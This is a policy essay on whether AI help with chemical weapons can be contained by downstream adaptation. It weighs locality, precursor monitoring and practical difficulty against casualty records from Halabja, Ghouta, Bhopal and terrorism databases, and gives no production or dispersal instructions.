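# Chemical Weapons and AI: Can the Harm Be Contained Downstream?

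## The claim that chemical harm can be contained after AI help has spread

A chemical weapon is a chemical that someone deliberately uses to kill or injure through its toxic properties. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) follows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in also including munitions and devices made specifically to weaponise such chemicals. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997.

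The classic agents fall into four families by their effect on the body. Nerve agents, such as sarin and VX, disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. Blister agents, such as sulfur mustard, burn the skin, eyes and airways. Choking agents attack the lungs, and blood agents keep the body from using oxygen. Some of these substances are also common industrial chemicals. Waterworks, for example, disinfect drinking water with chlorine, a choking agent. Nerve agents have almost no use except as weapons, so there is seldom a legitimate reason to make them in quantity. Industrial chemicals are generally far less toxic than nerve agents, but they already exist in bulk and the economy depends on them.

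Toxicity alone does not make an effective weapon. In the chemical chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), a compendium published by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, Marc-Michael Blum points out that states produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War. Few agents combined extreme toxicity with the physical properties that made them usable.

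The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023, but their use has continued. Blum's examples of use include sarin and chlorine in the Syrian civil war, sulfur mustard by Islamic State, and nerve agents in the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia keeps using chloropicrin, a toxic irritant, in Ukraine.

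On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. The underlying concern is usually called AI uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the most relevant case, in which an AI model advises a person as well as a human specialist would. The person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. With the model's advice, that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

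### Restriction and adaptation

Developers can try to keep AI help with chemical weapons from people who would misuse it. Several leading companies recently added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Such measures are a form of capability restriction, which means limiting which AI capabilities exist or who can use them.

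In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that restricting an AI capability gets harder over time, because a capability that is very expensive when it first appears becomes cheap quickly, often within a couple of years. A rule meant to keep a fixed level of ability away from everyone therefore has to cover more and more people, and it becomes more invasive and less effective. Toner would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which to build defences, but she concedes that very fast progress could make the buffer too short. Her examples come from biology and computer security. How long a buffer chemistry needs depends on defences that mostly predate AI.

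*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its bad effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In the paper's example, a developer builds a language model, which becomes available to many people. A criminal uses it to write deceptive emails, gets into a company's files, and sells what is there to a foreign state. Restricting AI means intervening in development or diffusion, while adapting to it means taking those two steps as given and intervening in the later three.

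Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence stops an attempt from doing its first damage, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues apply this scheme to election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers. They do not apply it to chemical weapons, so the table below extends their work.

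| Step | What it means for a chemical weapon | A measure that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can give expert-level help with chemistry | Restriction: the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Diffusion | People outside the developer's control obtain the model, for instance as an open-weight model that anyone can download | Restriction: the developer keeps the model on its own servers |
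| Use | Someone uses the model while trying to make a toxic agent | Avoidance: a supplier checks who is ordering a controlled chemical and refuses the sale |
| Initial harm | A release exposes people to the agent | Defence: police arrest the maker before any release |
| Impact | People die or suffer lasting injury, and the costs spread beyond those exposed | Remedy: emergency crews decontaminate and treat the victims |

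These categories can overlap. Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance, even though a prison sentence comes after the crime, because the threat of prison is meant to deter people beforehand. An arrest can serve as defence in one case and also deter the next plotter.

Blum recounts a German case from 2018 in which a supporter of Islamic State with no scientific background made small amounts of the plant toxin ricin, with guidance from contacts over a messaging service. The authorities arrested him before he could attack anyone. Blum remarks that an AI system trained on internet data could, in principle, have given similar instructions. The arrest would have been just as useful if it had. One advantage of adaptation is that a supplier's check, a police investigation or an antidote works in the same way whether the attacker learned from a textbook, an accomplice or a model.

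### The three premises

Proponents of containment argue that chemical harm could be limited even if restriction failed and anyone could consult a model that knew as much chemistry as a specialist. A release would harm only the people it reached, because toxic agents do not multiply or pass from victim to victim as a virus does. The attacker would still need precursors, the chemicals used to make a toxic agent, and governments and suppliers watch the important ones. The attacker would also have to produce and disperse the agent, which takes more than good advice.

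The strongest version of the claim adds that society could learn from early attacks. Societies often adapt by trial and error, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that this works badly when a single unchecked failure does permanent damage. A chemical attack could be terrible without being such a failure, because governments would survive it, investigate it and tighten their controls. Karnofsky describes the same pattern in fraud, where early incidents lead banks to invest in detection, and the potential for fraud shrinks before the losses become too large. If chemical attacks resembled fraud in this respect, society could tolerate the spread of some AI help and correct its defences as it went.

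No single author makes this whole case. Its parts come from writers with different purposes, and one of them, Karnofsky, lists chemical weapons among the dangers that could justify strong restrictions on AI. The three premises, called here locality, monitoring and difficulty, also differ in kind. Only monitoring is a form of adaptation, something people do and could do better. Locality depends on how chemicals behave, and difficulty depends largely on what attackers know and can do, which AI help directly affects.

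*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) most clearly states the argument that chemical harm stays local. Sandbrink accepts that AI could lower the barriers to chemical weapons, but expects any increase in their potential harm to stay limited because they are not transmissible. For biological weapons, he expects AI both to lower the barriers and to raise the maximum harm, by helping sophisticated groups design pathogens worse than any in nature. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* similarly puts biological weapons first, because pathogens replicate and spread, and has no separate entry for chemical weapons.

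The premise that chemical harm stays local would be in doubt if a single chemical attack caused, or was credibly modeled to cause, casualties on the scale of an epidemic, or if someone found an agent whose harm kept growing by itself after release. A high death toll in one city would not refute the premise, since local harm can be very large. A more toxic agent would increase the harm a release could do, but that harm would still have a limit. AI help that let one group attack many places at once would challenge the premise more, because each release would stay local but the combined damage would not.

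**Monitoring.** Karnofsky accepts that effective restrictions on key precursors and technologies could reduce the risk, though his example, DNA synthesis, is biological. He also finds it plausible that someone with the right expertise could make some chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to obtain. He does not separate the chemical agents from the biological ones, so it is unclear whether this applies to chemical weapons. If it does, monitoring protects much less than its defenders suppose.

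Blum thinks the Convention's verification tools work best against military programmes, which must fill munitions, store them and train troops. The small amounts that an assassin or saboteur needs are much easier to hide. The premise would be weaker if attackers had repeatedly got what they needed without a supplier, inspector or customs officer noticing, and stronger if reports of suspicious orders had repeatedly exposed plots.

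Monitoring also depends on funding that governments can withdraw. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Arnold and Mauroni describe a longer decline in American expertise on unconventional weapons. In 2013 Congress ended an annual report on countering their spread, and in 2019 the Defense Department closed an advisory committee. These changes don't show that precursor checks have failed, but they are a reason not to assume that monitoring will stay at its present level.

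**Difficulty.** The evidence for this premise is stronger for dispersal than for production. Blum describes the technological barriers to production as relatively low, and some agents and toxic industrial chemicals as easily accessible. He sees attackers fail at dispersal. Islamic State had significant resources and produced sulfur mustard, though of poor quality, but it had no meaningful success with it because it failed to weaponise the agent properly and had no adequate doctrine for its use. Blum also doubts that much of the toxin in the German ricin case would have survived the planned attack.

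Anyone who assumes that expert AI advice has spread cannot also count on ignorance to stop the attacker. The remaining difficulty has to come from something advice does not supply. People usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down. Sandbrink, writing about biology, thinks tailored instructions and troubleshooting might remove some of that barrier, but leaves open whether they would remove enough for people with little laboratory experience. Blum considers AI help with dispersal possible too, though he knew of no real case when he wrote in early 2025.

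Karnofsky outlines a direct test of whether AI can help people overcome the difficulty of producing and releasing chemical weapons. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise, then give one group the AI model and ordinary public sources and another group only the public sources. Both groups would attempt safe laboratory tasks as hard as the worst parts of weapons production and release. If the group with the model succeeded far more often, and often enough in absolute terms, the difficulty would no longer be much of a reason to think the harm can be contained. A null result would be reassuring for a while, but only about the models tested.

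Of the three premises, locality limits how bad an attack can be, while monitoring and difficulty limit how many attacks succeed. If monitoring and difficulty fail and locality holds, more attacks succeed, but the size of each is still limited. The situation is much worse with a contagious pathogen, because the defences have to work every time.

### What "bounded" can mean

People who call chemical harm "bounded" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

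In its narrowest sense, the claim that chemical harm can be contained means that one release can hurt only a limited number of people, because the agent does not spread or reproduce afterwards. This is the sense supported by the fact that chemical harm is local. In practice, the limit can still be high, and it varies with the agent and the place.

Claiming that total harm over time has a limit is much stronger than claiming that each attack does, because total harm also depends on the number of attacks. AI uplift mainly affects that number, by increasing how many people could carry out an attack. For biology, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a simple model that uses historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting to turn the results of AI capability tests into an estimate of overall attack risk. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering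 graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The same approach would suit chemistry, where it is still unclear how many more people could succeed and how many of them would try.

Finally, "bounded" can mean small enough to accept, which is a judgement about values and costs that chemistry cannot settle. Karnofsky offers one threshold. He considers an AI capability for the most demanding safeguards only if it brings a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. His category of chemical and biological weapons easily meets this threshold, with possible damage in the trillions, but he takes that figure from the COVID-19 pandemic. The cost of a pandemic is no guide to the cost of a chemical attack, and chemical weapons alone might not meet the threshold.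 Missing it would not make the harm acceptable, but the case for the most demanding safeguards would need another basis.

Direct damage may also be too narrow a measure. An opinion piece in TIME objects that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but give no such detail about chemical attacks. It warns that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. This is conjecture, but if even a few plotters moved from chemical to biological weapons, a chemical plot that hurt nobody would still be worth detecting. Blum is concerned that the norm against chemical weapons is eroding. He thinks the way states respond to seemingly lesser violations, such as the use of riot control agents in war, will almost certainly influence what malign actors decide to do.

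## Why a chemical release has a limit, and what the limit leaves open

A release puts a fixed quantity of a toxic chemical into the surroundings, and the chemical becomes less dangerous as it mixes with more air. Eventually there is too little in any one place to injure anyone. Victims may carry traces on their clothes and expose a rescuer, but this only moves some of the original chemical and does not make more of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a US research institute, described chemical weapons as doing relatively limited damage over small areas and dissipating fairly quickly.

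Biological weapons work through infection. A microorganism multiplies inside its victim, and some kinds then spread to other people. In its 2004 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) distinguished chemical from biological weapons by whether they cause harm through toxicity or infectivity. By that test, ricin counts as a chemical weapon even though a plant makes it, because it cannot multiply in the body.

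The difference matters most for how harm grows. Suppose a chemical release gives 100 people a fatal dose. Twice as much might kill 200, but it will often kill fewer, because some of the extra reaches people who already had a fatal dose, or places with nobody in them. Harm therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the amount released. Now suppose 100 people catch a contagious disease and each infects two others, who each infect two more, and so on. The tenth round alone would add about 100,000 cases, without any further effort by the attacker. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but the size of the initial release is still a poor guide to the final toll. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on resilience to global catastrophes, estimates that a biological catastrophe could directly kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, or more.

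Chemical attacks are also easier to notice than biological ones. Most chemical agents act within seconds or minutes, according to *Graphene-Based Sensors and Biosensors Fabricated via Pulsed Laser Deposition*, a review of detection technology. A biological agent can spread for days or weeks before anyone has symptoms. People near a chemical release usually learn quickly that something is wrong, and others can stay away.

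The limit rises with the quantity released, the toxicity of the substance and the number of unprotected people nearby. AI could raise it by helping someone find a more toxic agent. Meselson (1991) reported in *The Myth of Chemical Superweapons* that chemists had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and found nothing superior to the nerve and blister agents already in stockpiles, which is a reason to doubt that much better agents exist. WHO's guidance later mentioned rumours of nerve agents more powerful than VX. Computers have also made the search much faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery model, redirected towards toxicity, proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. Proposing a molecule is far easier than making it or turning it into a usable weapon. Even an agent ten times as toxic would increase the toll of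 a given release roughly tenfold at most.

### The 1993 comparison

The best-known attempt to compare chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in numbers is in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The office estimated how many people would die if a single missile or aircraft attacked a city. The table gives these estimates as orders of magnitude.

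| Weapon | Deaths from one missile | Deaths from one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin | About a hundred | Hundreds to thousands |
| Anthrax, a bacterium | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| Atomic bomb of the size used on Hiroshima | Tens of thousands | No estimate |
| Hydrogen bomb | About a million | No estimate |

The gap between sarin and anthrax is even wider than it looks, because the office assumed ten times as much sarin by weight. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so, like sarin, it harms only the people the release reaches. It kills far more of them in the model because a tiny amount can start an infection that grows inside the victim. The chemical toll is therefore low both because a chemical does not spread between people and because each victim has to receive a comparatively large dose. If the lack of contagion were the only constraint,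 the limit could be in the millions.

The office called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". It assumed that nobody had protection, that the attacker spread the agent efficiently, and that the city had between 3,000 and 10,000 people per square kilometre. It approximated the deaths by counting everyone inside the area where at least half would receive a fatal dose. Weather alone changed the estimate for sarin released from an aircraft about tenfold. The office warned that an attack could kill more people than it estimated under the best conditions for the attacker, and far fewer under poor conditions.

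In *Farewell to WMD*, Enemark (2011) objects that the office used no empirical data, and that officials and academics who cite its figures usually leave out the warning about its assumptions. Enemark is more worried about the anthrax estimates than the sarin ones. Enemark and the office largely agree on chemical weapons. Enemark considers their destructive power closer to that of conventional arms, and the office doubted whether "mass destruction" was the right term for them.

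The comparison is weak evidence for any particular death toll but better evidence that anthrax would kill more people than sarin. The office's estimates would have to be off by a factor of several hundred for sarin to match anthrax. The office also assumed that nobody had protection and that dispersal was efficient, which raised the sarin toll. But it counted only deaths, and some chemicals injure far more people than they kill. Enemark adds that nobody has data on the effects of using large numbers of chemical weapons against cities.

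A limit on the harm each weapon can do is little protection against someone who uses a great many. Ordinary bombs also have this limit, because explosions do not reproduce, but Enemark cites an estimate of 100,000 deaths from one night of firebombing in Tokyo in 1945.

### Attempts, success and deaths

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take the number of attacks into account by estimating harm over a year. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm that a success does. They apply this to cyberattacks and, less fully, to biological weapons. For chemical weapons, with harm measured in deaths, the formula is:

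Expected yearly deaths = serious attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success

The numbers in the next table are invented and only show how the formula works.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 2 | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| With AI help | 6 | 20% | 40 | 48 |
| With AI help and adaptation | 6 | 10% | 20 | 12 |

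In this example, AI help triples the number of attempts, quadruples the success rate and doubles the deaths per successful attack, so expected deaths rise 24-fold. Adaptation then halves both the success rate and the deaths per successful attack, which prevents three-quarters of the expected deaths but leaves six times as many as before AI help.

A limit on the harm from one release affects only the deaths per successful attack. Even if it had held that figure at 20 throughout, AI help would still have raised expected deaths from two a year to 24, because attacks would succeed more than once a year instead of once a decade. The limit does more to rule out the very worst year than to keep the average down. One rare success with a contagious pathogen could outweigh all the other attacks put together, whereas the total harm from chemicals depends much more on how often attackers succeed.

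Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and multiply the odds of getting through each one. The same method can be applied to a chemical attack, again with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at planning, 50% at obtaining materials, 50% at production and 40% at dispersal. The overall chance is 5%. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 10%. To reach the 20% in the table, it would also have to remove production as an obstacle. A stage that advice cannot help with therefore limits the overall chance. However, Anterola and colleagues caution that an attacker with several ways through a stage has better odds than an estimate based on a single route suggests.

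Researchers cannot yet replace these inventions with good measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial uncertainty about the size of AI-related chemical and biological risks, partly because realistic experiments could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

### Objections to relying on the limit

The most direct objection is that cheap expertise could lead to many more attacks. *AI and Cheap Weapons* is particularly concerned about weapons that require more spending on expertise than on materials, since AI can supply that expertise at a falling price. The harm from small attacks can also add up. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime, commonplace attacks such as phishing account for about 73% of the harm that AI adds, although they describe this pattern as a modelling choice, not a finding. They also suggest that once AI systems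 carry out cyberattacks by themselves, the number of attacks may depend on what the systems can do rather than how many people want to attack.

Chemical attacks are harder to multiply than software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Each attack needs its own materials, a place to work and people who will risk poisoning and arrest. Ten similar releases need about ten times as much agent as one, so the total quantity still limits the total harm. Causing ten million deaths would take 10,000 successful attacks that each killed a thousand people. These limits make a pandemic-sized toll from chemical terrorism very hard to imagine, but they offer less reassurance about a toll of hundreds or thousands a year, which many societies would find intolerable.

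Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that people who want to cause harm pick the tool most likely to achieve their goal, which for almost any real purpose means a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, all cheaper and more predictable than a pathogen. Many attackers will therefore choose bombs or guns over chemicals. But by the same reasoning, chemical weapons are more attractive than biological ones, and the Office of Technology Assessment also thought them considerably more likely to be used in future. So although each chemical attack has a lower limit on the harm it can do, there may be more attempts than with biological weapons.

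Simultaneous attacks are a harder problem than repeated ones. The case for learning by trial and error depends on time between attacks, and a group that struck several cities on the same day would leave none. Hospitals that normally lend each other staff and antidotes would all need them at once. The amount of agent would still limit the harm, but emergency services could do less to keep it below that limit.

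An attacker who caused a release at an industrial plant would not have to make the chemical. Industry holds far larger quantities than a clandestine laboratory could produce, so the limit on harm is much higher. Accidents can do the same damage, and DevelopmentAid's *WHO updates clinical guidance on toxic chemical exposures* (2026) reports a growing risk from accidental leaks of toxic industrial chemicals.

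A chemical cloud from a factory thins out and does not reproduce, but it could still do serious harm. Planners know where the factory is, so they can guard it, reduce the quantities stored there and prepare the people who live nearby. The risk of accidents justifies much of this work anyway. AI advice on making chemical agents matters less here, although AI help with breaking into a plant's computers could matter more.

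States can have industrial quantities of chemical agents and the military means to deliver them. Meselson estimates that chemical weapons caused about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, or some 450,000 dead and injured. Yet they did not decide the war, which Meselson attributes to effective protection. Modern masks and clothing stop the known agents almost completely, and states that used gas in later wars used it against people who had little or no such equipment. Early in the Second World War, Britain gave tens of millions of gas masks to civilians. British and German experts concluded that gas attacks on British cities would then cause fewer casualties than the same weight of explosives.

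That adaptation was impressive, but it required a government that expected gas attacks and a population trained for them. Iraq's attacks on Kurdish towns in 1988 showed what can happen to civilians without protection. Meselson considered people in poorer countries the most exposed.

AI advice probably helps a state less than it helps a novice, since a state can already employ chemists. In *Who Should We Fear More*, a simple mathematical model of biological risk, an attack that takes many steps probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. If chemistry follows the same pattern and AI makes some steps trivial, more of the risk would come from small groups. Their releases would usually be smaller than a state's, but there could be many more of them.

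The physical limit on a chemical release does not apply to its political and psychological effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as linear and first-order, meaning that the harm follows directly from the attack. This is accurate for the poisoning itself, but it leaves out what frightened people and governments do next. Chin acknowledges that writers on AI risk often neglect such second-order effects.

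The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of Iraq firing conventional missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, apparently to provoke retaliation and so persuade Arab states to leave the coalition against Iraq. The missiles had little direct military effect, but the office thought their political effect might have been enormous. Chemical warheads might have made Israeli retaliation more likely, and Iraq had to consider that Israel could respond with nuclear weapons. A chemical attack with a local death toll could therefore have led to a far larger disaster.

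The label "weapons of mass destruction" may make such reactions worse. The Cato Institute notes that US law has applied it to chemical weapons since 1992, and Enemark argues that it exaggerates their power. Meselson thought that the greatest harm these weapons did in the Gulf War may have come from fear, and that ill-informed reports sustained this fear by underestimating modern protection.

Defenders of the containment argument can answer that these effects depend on human decisions, and that governments can prepare to make better ones. Accurate public information would reduce panic, and a reliable investigation would make a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong party. Both remedies could save many lives, but governments have to prepare them before an attack, whereas a chemical dilutes without any preparation.

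## The casualty record of wars, accidents and terrorist attacks

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish town of Halabja with sulfur mustard and nerve agents. Nobody made a full count of the dead. Human Rights Watch later reported that interviews with survivors had produced more than 3,200 names, and the most often quoted figure is about 5,000. The attack injured thousands more, and sulfur mustard can leave survivors with lung, eye and skin disease for decades.

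In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs outside Damascus. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, gives an estimate of roughly 1,400 dead, close to the 1,429 that the US government announced within days. British intelligence put the toll at at least 350. French intelligence confirmed 281 deaths from videos but considered a toll of up to about 1,500 consistent with its modelling.

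The counts differ partly because they required different levels of proof. *Epidemiological findings of major chemical attacks in the Syrian war* used records of individual deaths from the Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian monitoring group. The paper found 1,206 direct deaths from chemical attacks across Syria between March 2011 and April 2017, fewer than the usual estimate for Ghouta alone.

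The last large attack in that period was in April 2017, when Syrian government forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun, a town in the north-west. UN investigators counted at least 83 dead and 293 injured, while local health authorities reported 89 dead and more than 500 injured. These figures exclude illness that lasted or appeared later. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, a study of civilian survivors, describes lasting neurological, respiratory and psychological harm from Syria's chemical attacks.

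The worst industrial disaster killed about as many people as Halabja, or several times more, depending on the estimate. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic industrial chemical, over the surrounding neighbourhoods at night. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) gives more than 3,700 deaths and perhaps 20,000 injuries. Amnesty International estimated that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. India's government eventually counted over 550,000 injuries, most of them temporary. The estimates of deaths vary widely, partly because many survivors developed chronic lung and eye disease. The higher estimates include people who died years later, and it is hard to establish how many of them the gas killed.

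In all four cases the harm stayed within one town or city, but in Bhopal it reached half a million people. By number of injuries, that one leak was as large as many epidemics.

The limit on how many people a single release could kill also did not restrain a state that could kill repeatedly. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a systematic review, identifies 121 instances of chemical warfare since antiquity, with at least 2.9 million recorded deaths. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, so most of the total presumably comes from the Nazi extermination camps. There the German state murdered group after group of prisoners with gas for years, with a degree of control over its victims that no terrorist has had.

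### How the databases count terrorism

Most figures on chemical terrorism come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. START built two databases with different rules, and readers who confuse them will badly misjudge the risk.

The Global Terrorism Database covers terrorism of every kind since 1970 but excludes violence by states. It includes failed attacks but not plots that were never attempted. This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025), which notes that failed incidents are missing from the data but classes about 22% of the incidents it analysed as unsuccessful. The database has a separate category for fake weapons, which keeps many hoaxes out of the chemical count.

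START's other database covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events, but includes events from much earlier stages of planning. Its earlier version, the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, included attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", the first steps towards a plot. START's researchers explained on War on the Rocks in 2014 that a group merely discussing whether to seek a CBRN agent could count as a plot.

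*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists the criteria for the later version of the database. An event must be intentional, it must involve actual, planned or threatened violence, and the perpetrator must be a non-state actor. The criteria don't mention hoaxes, though an empty threat might seem to qualify. The database records the chemical an attacker intended to use, even if they ended up with a different one.

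Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the latest version of the database, which holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Only 284 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest never reached the stage of an attempt. Counting all 593 as attacks therefore roughly doubles their apparent frequency.

Three medical papers use the Global Terrorism Database to count deaths from chemical attacks: *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019), *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022), and *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*. The table lists their counts beside those based on START's specialised database.

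| Analysis | Years | Events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 1970–2015 | 292 chemical incidents | About 2,000 (from an average of seven per incident) |
| Tin and Ciottone | 1970–2019 | 292 attacks with a chemical as the primary weapon | 284 |
| *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* | 1970–2018 | 347 chemical attacks | 921 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | 434 chemical events, including plots | 965 |
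| National Academies | 1990–2020 | About 400 chemical events, including plots | At least 150, possibly over 900 |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | 593 events of all four types, including plots | 546 |

Two of these papers cover the same number of incidents, but their death tolls differ sevenfold. Only about six of the incidents that Santos and colleagues analysed involved nerve gas, but these killed an average of 224 people each, or about 1,350 in all. No terrorist group is known to have killed that many people with a nerve agent. The six almost certainly include Ghouta, a state attack that does not belong in a count of terrorism and could alone account for most of the deaths in fifty years of data.

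The other discrepancies come from differences in what was counted. Tin and colleagues seem to have counted all deaths in an event, including those caused by explosives, whereas Binder counts only people known to have died from the agent itself. Tin and colleagues also report 2.2 deaths per chemical "attack", but they divided by all 434 events, many of which were plots that hurt nobody. The National Academies' figure is low because they left out doubtful reports, including one of a Khmer Rouge attack that killed 200 people in 1996.

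Injury counts are less reliable. Published figures for Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway range from about a thousand to more than 5,500. The number of chemical attacks by the Islamic State is also uncertain. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, cites a private tally of 76 up to October 2017 but suspects it is substantially inflated. The reports came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State itself, and both had reasons to exaggerate.

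Ideologically motivated non-state attackers probably killed between 150 and 1,000 people worldwide with chemicals in the three decades after 1990, or roughly five to thirty a year.

### What attackers used, and how few of them killed

Santos and colleagues found that chemical attacks made up only 0.19% of the 156,772 terrorist incidents recorded from 1970 to 2015. Of the chemical attacks, about two-fifths involved an unidentified chemical. Corrosives, which include acid, accounted for 23%, tear gas and similar sprays for 12%, cyanide for 8% and nerve gas for 2%. Acid was also the most common weapon in Tin and Ciottone's count. Much of the record concerns attacks that could never have killed many people. An acid attack can maim its victim for life, but it is poor evidence about what a cloud of toxic gas would do to a crowd.

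Deaths are concentrated in very few attacks. According to the National Academies, about 80% of the perpetrators who sought or used chemicals killed nobody, and fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties. In Binder's data, which include a small number of attacks with other materials, 65 of the 284 attacks or attempts are known to have killed someone. State attacks follow the same pattern. In the Syrian records up to 2017, five attacks caused 1,084 of the 1,206 deaths, and 97.6% of those 1,084 people were civilians. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* counts at least 222 chemical attacks in Syria by 2023, so most must have killed few people or none.

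The distribution is so lopsided that the average death toll is a poor guide to the next attack. It is too high for nearly all attacks and far too low for the few deadliest. This also changes how AI uplift should be judged. Ten more typical attackers might add almost nothing to the death toll, while help that turned one of them into a rare mass killer could add more deaths than a decade of ordinary attacks. More attempts also raise the chance that one of them kills far more people than any before it.

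The number of attempts has been falling. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found a peak of 32 incidents in 2016 and three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. Binder sees a general decline since about 2000, after a surge of attacks by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s. Al-Qaeda in Iraq interrupted the decline with another surge in 2007, as did the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. All the attacks recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia.

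Over the same period, the internet made a great deal of chemical knowledge available to anyone, and no lasting rise in attacks followed. This is mildly reassuring about AI. However, an AI system can give advice and answer follow-up questions, unlike a page of search results, and the Islamic State's loss of territory may explain much of the recent decline in attacks.

These totals exclude ordinary criminals, who have been about as deadly. The National Academies report that perpetrators without an ideology killed at least 230 people between 1990 and 2020. START has begun a separate database for them, and Binder reports that its first 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of the worst harm was unintended, because the perpetrators did not know or care what the chemical would do to bystanders.

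### Is the limit in the chemistry or in the attackers?

Sarin killed about a hundred times as many people in Ghouta as in the Tokyo subway. Both attacks used the same agent but differed in quantity, means of delivery and access to medical care, so sarin's toxicity cannot explain why the Tokyo toll was so low. Bhopal is a stronger example because the chemical there was less toxic than sarin and nobody had chosen it as a weapon, yet it killed more people than all the non-state attacks in START's data combined, by any published count.

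A single release could therefore kill far more people than any terrorist chemical attack has. The Office of Technology Assessment modeled an attack by a single aircraft carrying sarin and estimated hundreds to thousands of deaths. That range looks reasonable beside these cases, though the Halabja attack used more than one aircraft. Larger estimates deserve suspicion. The National Academies repeat an estimate that 123 American facilities held enough toxic material to kill a million people or more. That number appears to come from regulatory worst-case scenarios, which counted everyone living where a toxic cloud might travel. Any one release would expose only a fraction of those people and kill fewer still.

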